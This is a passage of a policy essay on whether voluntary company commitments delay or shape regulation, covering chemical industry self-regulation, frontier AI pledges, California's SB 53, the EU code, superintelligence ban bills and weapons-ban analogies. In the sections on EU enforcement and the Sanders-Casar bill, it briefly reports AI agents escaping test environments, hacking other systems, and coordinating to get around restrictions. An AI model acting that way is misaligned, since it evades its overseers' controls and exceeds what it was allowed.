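The best direct evidence comes from experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz. They tested three groups that might press for environmental rules: voters, activists (reached with help from the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group) and government officials. Participants learned about companies' voluntary programmes and then gave their views on government regulation. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to ask for strict laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

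This response from activists and officials is surprising, because one would expect them to be harder to placate than ordinary voters. Malhotra suggests in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that the same thing may happen in finance, where stock exchanges halt trading during a crash and may avoid a government tax by doing so.

The experiments measured what people said they wanted shortly after reading about a programme. They did not measure whether a law followed, and a campaign has years to point out that companies are breaking their promises. The experiments also concerned pollution, and voters might react differently to weapons, or to a technology that worries them more than it did when the companies made their promises. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a 2019 article, calls the experiments a notable exception, because scholars had generally not asked whether private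 rules change what voters want from government. Researchers have studied AI companies' promises less than the chemical industry's, partly because there has been less time to see what becomes of them.

The finding about whole industries matters most for AI. Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 each acted alone while competitors sold to the Pentagon, so their promises probably did little to reassure anyone. A commitment signed by all the leading companies would be more likely to delay a law.

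### Do companies keep such promises?

A promise that delays a law does less harm if the companies keep it. The American chemical industry is a good test case. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the industry kept falling. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

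In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the programme with other firms, using the pollution figures that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

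Comparing raw tonnage would have been misleading, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, based on the smallest spill that a company must report. This threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would release in a given year. A factory's score was its actual releases minus its predicted releases, so a score above zero meant that it was dirtier than similar factories.

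The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that stayed out, and they polluted more for their line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement disappeared in a stricter test that compared each firm with itself over time, so King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but none of their tests showed that it had helped.

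The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade, and it improved faster after 1990. The speed-up came from non-members, while members kept improving at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, who studied some of the same years, found lower releases in states where conservation groups had more members. Together, the two studies suggest that factories responded more to the threat of regulation than to the joint promise, although neither tested one explanation against the other.

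Responsible Care had obvious weaknesses, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded themselves, set their own targets and, in the association's words, moved "at the pace that's right for them". The association had expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements, and it did not require outside certification until after the study.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the nuclear industry, drawing on the work of Joseph Rees. American nuclear operators had also set up an institute to check on each other, and Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, they competed little with one another, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. Twice the institute gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission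 ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox are rightly careful about building a theory on two industries, but the comparison fits the economists' view that firms cheat on joint promises when nobody can punish them.

### When a voluntary standard becomes law

Voluntary rules can also become the basis for binding ones. Before 1970, American engineers, manufacturers and insurers had written many voluntary safety standards for machines, ladders, electrical wiring and much else. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required the labor secretary to turn existing national consensus standards into binding rules within two years, without the usual lengthy procedure, unless doing so would not improve safety. The new safety agency issued most of these rules in 1971, and its inspectors could then fine employers for violating standards that had been voluntary.

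The agency got a body of detailed rules in months that would have taken it many years to write. Some of the rules were bad, because a trivial or outdated recommendation harms no one while a standard is voluntary. In 1978 the agency revoked more than 900 provisions that critics had ridiculed as nitpicking. Even so, the voluntary standards made the law easier to pass and quicker to apply in this case.

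| Voluntary limit | Who could punish a breach | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's weapons pledge | Its own staff | Google withdrew it after almost seven years |
| Anthropic's two limits | A court, if Anthropic learned of the breach | The Pentagon turned to OpenAI |
| Responsible Care | The trade association, which expelled nobody | Members improved no faster than other firms |
| The nuclear operators' institute | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safety improved, by Rees's account |
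| American workplace safety standards | Nobody until 1971, then federal inspectors | The standards became law |

These cases differ in what legislators had already decided. Congress had decided to regulate workplaces when it adopted the voluntary standards, and the nuclear regulator existed before the operators' institute. No regulator backed Responsible Care, which the chemical industry created to win back public confidence.

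The form of the standard also mattered. Congress could turn a standard for machine guards into law almost unchanged because an inspector can check whether a machine has one. It could not have done the same with a code that let each company choose its own target for reducing waste. Competition can also help, as it did with DuPont and CFCs, because a firm that has already accepted a limit usually has some reason to want its rivals to face it.

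Company promises have not yet delayed any law on autonomous weapons, because the governments that could have made one were not trying to. The dispute with Anthropic resulted largely from that lack of law. If Congress had required human control over lethal force and limited AI surveillance of Americans, "any lawful use" would have excluded most of what Amodei objected to. The same limits would also have applied to the Pentagon's use of AI from OpenAI, Google and every other supplier, without giving any of them a veto.

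## Frontier AI campaigns and government documents, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but none did. Since then campaigners have asked for safety tests, a pause and a ban, while governments and companies have published promises, orders, declarations and a few laws. Heads of AI companies have signed campaign texts and asked governments for rules, whereas the makers of landmines never joined the campaign against them.

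| Date | Text | Type | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | FLI's pause letter | Campaign | No company paused |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | Campaign | Proposed no particular rule |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Voluntary commitment | Revocable |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | Unilateral policy | Revoked in January 2025 |
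| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Political declaration | Revocable |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Voluntary commitment | Revocable |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Bill | Vetoed |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Revocable, but the law still applies |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Statute | Binding since January 2026 |
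| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Campaign | No government has adopted the ban |
| March 2026 | US bill to halt data center building | Bill | Proposed |
| June 2026 | Trump's order on access to models before release | Unilateral policy | Revocable |
| August 2026 | EU powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models | Statute | Binding |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Proposed |
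| November 2026 | Britain's "Manchester Compact" | International agreement | Proposed |

### Two letters and eight promises, 2023

The pause letter, which had more than 1,000 signatories at first, called on companies to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI.

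On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit signatories to any particular action, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

On 21 July seven companies, including those three, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to let insiders and outsiders test new models for dangers before release (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward people who report weaknesses. They also promised to label AI-made images and sound, publish what their models can and can't do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September,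 and Apple signed in July 2024.

The pause letter came four months before the commitments and the extinction statement seven weeks before, so both could have contributed to them. But Vice President Kamala Harris had already met the heads of four of the companies on 4 May, so the extinction statement can't have started the talks. The White House had also published a "blueprint" for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, so government work on AI rules began before either appeared.

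The pause letter and the commitments share some wording. Both call for watermarks on AI-made material and for independent experts to check companies' safety work, though the commitments do so in a weaker form. Neither idea was new. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before the letter appeared. The most striking overlap is that both documents use GPT-4 as the dividing line. The letter's signatories wanted nobody to train a more powerful model, while the companies promised to test more powerful models before releasing them.

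The White House did not publish drafts, so there is little record of how the text was written. The most likely account is that the letters, along with the sudden popularity of ChatGPT, made officials want an announcement that summer, and that most of its content came from the companies' existing practices. The announcement did not include the campaigners' central demand.

President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with an executive order. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order made part of the voluntary commitments mandatory, but a later president could revoke it without Congress. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The voluntary commitments outlived the order, largely because nobody enforced them.

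Two days after Biden's order, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China and the United States both signed, which they have not done for any text on autonomous weapons outside the UN. The declaration created no obligations. Its more lasting result was an institute that Britain founded that month to test frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute.

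### Did the companies keep their promises?

The most careful study of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no checks in the commitments' own words, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what it promised. They made 480 judgments across sixteen companies.

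OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%, or 54% in the conference version. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of the signatories founded soon after making their promises, took the top six places, with at least 60% each. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%, or about 8 of 48 checks passed (three per company).

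These figures reflect what companies disclosed at least as much as how well they behaved. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security that never discussed it publicly would have scored zero on security. Some signatories also barely develop their own models, so the commitment on model weights was a poor fit for them. There is also no comparison with what the same companies would have done without signing. OpenAI was publishing safety reports before July 2023, and its high score may reflect habits it already had.

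Wang and colleagues' criticism of how the commitments were designed is stronger. They point out that nobody created a way to monitor the commitments, and that many were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had met them. In December 2024, seventeen months after the first commitments, staff at the Brennan Center (2025), a legal research institute at New York University, emailed signatories such as Amazon to ask for a statement on their progress.

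Campaigners also grade companies. FLI's AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave no company more than a D for its plans to control systems as capable as people. FLI wants a ban on superintelligence, so it has a reason to grade harshly. But companies that publicly say their work could be catastrophic should expect strict grading on that subject.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe, South Korea and the Middle East each promised to publish a safety framework naming the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. They agreed to publish the frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

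The Seoul commitments gave campaigners a text to quote. In March 2025 Google released a version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and it published the safety report weeks later. The campaign group PauseAI then organised a letter in which sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The Seoul text asks for transparency but sets no deadline for a report, so Google could defend itself on the wording, even though releasing the model first defeats much of the purpose of the report.

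Companies have also rewritten the frameworks:

- **OpenAI** promised in April 2025 to halt development of a model that reached its "critical" level of danger until it had adequate safeguards. In the same document it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- **Anthropic** promised in 2023 to pause whenever its models outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to do so alone, explaining that stopping would not help if competitors went on.

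Anthropic's reason is fair, and it is the free-rider problem that Segerson and Miceli described for polluters. But it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise and received much credit for it.

In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their own pledges. "Stand by your words," Sanders (2026) told them. "Pause AI development." The letter is a clear example of accountability politics, but the sentence he quoted from Anthropic was the one the company had abandoned six months before. His quotation from OpenAI was still current. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) noted that OpenAI had slowed the release of its newest model, Astra, the week before. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

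OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the UK AI Security Institute wrote in December 2026 that its own tests supported that rating. OpenAI had promised to stop at that threshold unless its safeguards were good enough, and it also decides whether they are.

### The argument over voluntary commitments

Defenders of the commitments mostly see them as a first step. Several told Transformer, for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that promises are faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Congress was unlikely to legislate in 2023, so the realistic alternative was nothing. The companies had also agreed that the commitments would last until regulations on the same subjects took effect, so on paper they were an interim measure.

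Critics answer that a promise can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. For example, a company can truthfully report that outsiders red-teamed its model without revealing what they tested for or what they found. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told reporters in September 2026 that letting companies make commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

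By then the companies were asking for rules as well. On 23 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that governments had to set safeguards. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted common standards for testing and a way to verify what models can do. Analysts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were trying to win public favor and set the terms of their own supervision. The companies could have those motives and still be sincere. DuPont also stood to gain from the CFC rule it favored. The test of sincerity is whether a company supports a specific bill that would hurt its own interests.

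### California turns a promise into a duty

In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and answer in court if it contributed to certain mass harms. Wiener argued that the companies had already promised most of this.

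OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than a hundred employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He also asked a group of academics for advice.

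Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for mass harm. A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it judges and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it
- report serious safety incidents to the state within fifteen days
- protect employees who raise concerns.

The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

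There is strong evidence that the companies' frameworks influenced SB 53. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the law. Like theirs, the "frontier AI framework" that SB 53 requires includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to take at each one, outside assessment, and security for model weights. In the law's findings, legislators noted that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was not consistent enough. Congress had also turned industry practice into law in 1970, when it adopted industry's safety standards for workplaces.

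The companies therefore had some influence over the rule that binds them. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, and a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new one with a justification. In December 2025 Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 and kept its older safety policy, which included a promise to pause, as a voluntary one. The law had little bearing on Anthropic's weakening of that promise two months later.

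In August 2025 OpenAI suggested to Newsom that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency, but Newsom went on to sign the statute. The proposal is the clearest case in the AI record of a company offering a voluntary commitment as a substitute for a statute.

### Europe's code and its fines

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Independent experts wrote a code of practice explaining how to do this. They took comments from companies, academics and civil society on several drafts and published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

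Like SB 53, the code calls for a written safety framework with risk levels and matching safeguards, which the leading companies already had. In some places it calls for more, such as outside evaluation of risky models. Lobbyists pressed to delay or soften the rules, and in July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

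Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These powers may soon be tested for the first time. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption covers such testing. Even if the companies win that argument, they will have had to defend themselves to a regulator that can fine them, which nobody could have required under the White House commitments.

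### The attempt to override state law

American companies would rather deal with one national rule than fifty state ones, and many would prefer a light national rule or none. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Republican governors were among those who objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

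The Independent reported that President Trump revived the idea that autumn, but Congress did not act. In December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 took effect on schedule in January 2026. New York had passed a similar law the month before.

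Companies also spent on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports candidates who want a light national framework in place of state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor regulation. Unlike the American chemical producers of 1989, the AI industry does not lobby as a bloc, which helps explain why a blanket override of state laws failed.

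Meanwhile the federal government went back to arrangements it could change at will. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, though companies had no published standard to meet. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A voluntary commitment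 backed by an unwritten threat can restrict a company more than SB 53 does, and can end abruptly.

### From a statement to a bill

On 22 October 2025 FLI launched another short text, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

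Eleven months later Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Here there is direct evidence that the campaign's text reached Sanders. In March 2026 he had introduced a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, to halt the building of large data centers until Congress regulated AI. Its findings quote both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement word for word. On 15 September, between announcing the ban and unveiling it, Sanders spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, which FLI lists among its own projects.

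The content of the ban is a different matter.

| | Superintelligence statement | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which AI | Can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | Can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could disempower humanity |
| How long | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Permanently |
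| Other advanced AI | Not covered | A pause until a new federal department sets rules |
| Penalties | None proposed | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |

The bill's definition, in the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is much broader than the campaign's. It is closer to the one in Republican senator Josh Hawley's bill, introduced on 29 September 2025, three weeks before FLI's statement. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes Hawley's plan for compulsory government testing of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day. He also defined superintelligence as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance, and included systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The drafters probably started from his definition and took the demand for a ban from the campaign. The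 pause until a regulator is ready is closer to the 2023 letter, whose signatories asked for a moratorium and new authorities dedicated to AI.

Sanders gave other reasons for acting when he did. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites incidents that summer, including one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around restrictions, which the company took nearly two weeks to notice. It then quotes the companies' promises to stop, which were meant to show that no law was needed, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

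The bill has unusual supporters for a ban, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Some safety advocates were more cautious, including Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

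The strongest objection to the bill is that it may cover existing models. Besides superintelligence, it would forbid anyone to develop, fund or possess a system with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first trait is the capacity to automate AI research, and that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models have it. By that reading, the leading companies would be breaking the law the day it passed. This is a defect in a bill that its sponsors present as a ban on something that doesn't exist yet. The broad coverage could also be deliberate, since people who think current models are dangerous might want to stop them. Either way, companies would have to give up products they are selling, so the bill is not really a pre-emptive ban like the one on blinding lasers.

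Casar seems to have taken the point. In November he proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, which he thought might attract Republicans. A milder bill already existed. Common Dreams reported that on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other House members, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for AI agents. The timing suggests a response to the ban, but the same incidents could have prompted both.

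### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants an international text instead. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. On 30 November he gave it a name and four parts, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
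- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage risk.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The visible source of this text is the government's own experts. In a letter dated the day before, the leaders of the AI Security Institute warned Burnham that there is no known way to make a model behave reliably as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The second and third parts resemble the White House and Seoul commitments, but add outside checking. Campaigners against autonomous weapons would recognize Burnham's slogan that humans must always retain control, but the phrase was common by 2026, so it is poor evidence that he borrowed it from them.

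The G20 works by consensus and its communiqués create no legal duties, so the compact would most likely be a political declaration. Burnham also needs the agreement of the United States, whose delegate to the Security Council had already rejected a "new global governance structure" for AI. That same week, Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme".

The compact may also keep Britain from passing its own law. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies making the most powerful models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers now put the international agreement ahead of a domestic bill, despite pressure from parliament. They can argue that a law binding only companies in Britain would cover little, because most of the leading companies are American.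 But California is smaller than Britain and has passed its own law, and ministers can use the unfinished agreement as a reason to postpone a British one for as long as the talks last.

### What the laws cover

The binding rules in force come from the EU and a few American states. They mainly require developers to assess risks, write down their plans, follow them and report incidents, and none limits how capable a model may be. Such limits appear only in bills and petitions. The one US federal control strong enough to take a model off the market in 2026 relied on export powers and an order that the next president could revoke.

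OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their promises after the threat of federal regulation in the United States had fallen. OpenAI added its escape clause three months after Trump revoked Biden's order, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone in the second year of an administration hostile to regulation. The model of pre-emptive self-regulation predicts that companies will do this when binding rules become less likely, but competition explains the changes just as well, and Anthropic gave it as its reason. When they made these changes, both companies already faced binding rules in Europe, and Anthropic also faced them in California, so their promises could no longer prevent those rules.

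The commitments of 2023 and 2024 seem to have done more to shape laws than to prevent them. As with the Pentagon's wording on blinding lasers, the party that had already written limits for itself supplied much of the text, and the law required little more than those limits. In Washington, the commitments were not needed to prevent a law, because Congress was not close to passing one.

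## Which lessons from the weapons campaigns apply to frontier AI

Campaigners for a legal limit on AI capabilities often argue that governments have given up dangerous technology before. The weapons campaigns are the best examples of outsiders persuading governments to do so, but frontier AI resembles the weapons they targeted in only some respects.

### Five cases compared

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
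| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible victims | Few, but blindness is easy to imagine | Many, with photographs | Many, with filmed evidence | No characteristic injury | None of the catastrophe campaigners fear |
| Military or commercial value | Low | Marginal for most armies in the 1990s | Moderate | High and rising | Very high, for companies and armies |
| Definable object | Yes, by its design | Yes | Yes, after long arguments over exceptions | Poorly, because autonomy is a function | Yes for a training run, no for superintelligence |
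| Producers | A few | More than 50 countries at the peak | 18 countries still make them or have not ruled it out | Many, and growing | A handful of companies, mainly American and Chinese |
| Checking compliance | Hard | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Very hard | Feasible for large training runs, very hard for use |
| Supportive middle powers | Sweden and Switzerland | Canada, Belgium, Austria | Norway, Ireland, Austria | Many, but no host for a treaty conference | Some leaders and legislators, apparently no host |
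| Forum without a veto | None, and none needed | Ottawa Process | Oslo Process | UN General Assembly, so far only for resolutions | UN General Assembly, not yet used for a treaty |

Landmine campaigners could show amputees, and cluster munition campaigners could show bomblets hanging from trees. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, expected the lack of casualties to hold back a ban on autonomous weapons. Armed drones and AI targeting aids have since harmed civilians in several wars, but a photograph can't show whether a person or a machine chose the target. Frontier AI has caused real incidents, but none looks like the extinction that campaigners warn about, so those campaigners have to rely on scientists' forecasts.

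The most important lesson is probably that weapons are harder to ban when their owners value them more. Horowitz and Macdonald thought landmines were easier to ban partly because newer technology had overtaken them. Cluster munitions were more valuable, and several owners kept them. American private investment in AI, one sign of its value, approached $286 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with successful cases of arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable on most of them, though it describes the assessment as qualitative. It argues that the main barrier is that governments can't restrict military AI without also restricting AI used in the economy. In 1995 delegates could ban blinding lasers without banning laser range finders. But an AI model that finds flaws in a bank's software for engineers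 to fix can also find them for an attacker.

Frontier AI is easier to define than autonomous weapons in one way, because a law can set a threshold for the number of computing operations used to train a model. But campaigners define superintelligence by what it can do, which nobody can test until somebody has built it. Governments agreed to ban landmines before they settled the definition, as Horowitz and Macdonald point out, and that worked because everyone already knew what a mine was.

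For campaigners, the most promising feature of frontier AI seems to be its small number of producers. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti 2026) lists three choke points: TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and NVIDIA in the United States designs most of them. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, but few people dispute this description of the industry. The data centers that train the largest models also use as much power as a small city and are visible in satellite images.

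Checking compliance with limits on AI gets much harder once a model has been trained. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), but the finished model can run on a few. The landmine and cluster munition treaties have no inspectors, but mines and duds stay in the ground for outsiders to find. Violations of limits on blinding lasers or autonomous weapons would leave less evidence, and a software update can let a drone attack without human permission.

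Middle powers hosted the Ottawa talks on landmines and the Oslo talks on cluster munitions. Blinding lasers needed no separate forum because the United States changed its position. Many middle powers support a treaty on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, six governments co-sponsored a New York meeting where ministers urged states to start negotiating, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who want binding limits on superintelligence. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that some experts hope Canada will lead. A General Assembly vote could start treaty talks, as one did for nuclear weapons in 2016, but a government would have to propose the resolution.

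### Have governments given up valuable technology before?

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law of emerging technology, thinks people underestimate how often governments have delayed or abandoned technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists examples. Between 31 and 38 countries considered or started nuclear weapons programmes, and most stopped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological "death dust". He argues that failed arms control is easier to remember than a weapon that nobody built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

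This is a good reason to doubt claims that restraint never happens, but Maas does not conclude that restraint is likely for AI. Governments found it easier to stop pursuing a technology when it had a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, or a public that disliked it. He thinks AI mostly lacks these features. It also lacks many of the features that made joint weapons bans possible. Since he wrote, AI companies have found more profitable uses and governments have become more interested, so stopping has probably become harder. Public dislike of AI may be the one condition that has not shifted in that direction.

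### A treaty without the leading powers

Charli Carpenter's argument for leaving the CCW, in World Politics Review, is also the best argument for acting without the great powers. She writes that small and middle powers made the strongest weapons bans by working with NGOs under majority rules that they wrote themselves. Many states whose compliance mattered did not join these treaties, but she argues that the treaties "dramatically altered even the behavior of nonsignatories". Researchers writing for Uppsala University (2026) similarly advise that, on military AI, serious states should stop waiting for CCW-style consensus and build a coalition that can act.

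Des Browne, the British defence secretary who withdrew two types of cluster munition in 2007, applies a lesson from the weapons campaigns to superintelligence. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he wants Britain to ban it at home and then build a coalition for a global ban.

The record on landmines partly supports Carpenter. Most countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty stopped making mines, but the United States sent mines to Ukraine when they seemed useful again. Her nuclear example is weaker. She suggests that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons may have helped prompt a joint statement by the five main nuclear powers that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement repeated a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985, and none of the five gave up its weapons.

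The larger problem is that the catastrophe Browne fears could come from one AI system built anywhere. Each country that gives up landmines prevents the injuries its own mines would have caused, so a treaty with 160 members does a lot of good even if Russia stays out. But if all the companies able to build such a system were in the United States and China, a ban by every other country would not stop any of them.

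Carpenter's argument therefore suits AI weapons much better than AI development. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, a post on the ICRC's blog, Owuamanam (2026) takes up Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI and asks for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed to target people. An army that obeyed such a treaty would spare some people even if other armies did not.

### The United States and China first

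The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, instead proposes starting a treaty with the United States and China. Under its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), other countries would join later, and those that stayed out would not be allowed advanced AI chips.

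MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains how the draft would work:

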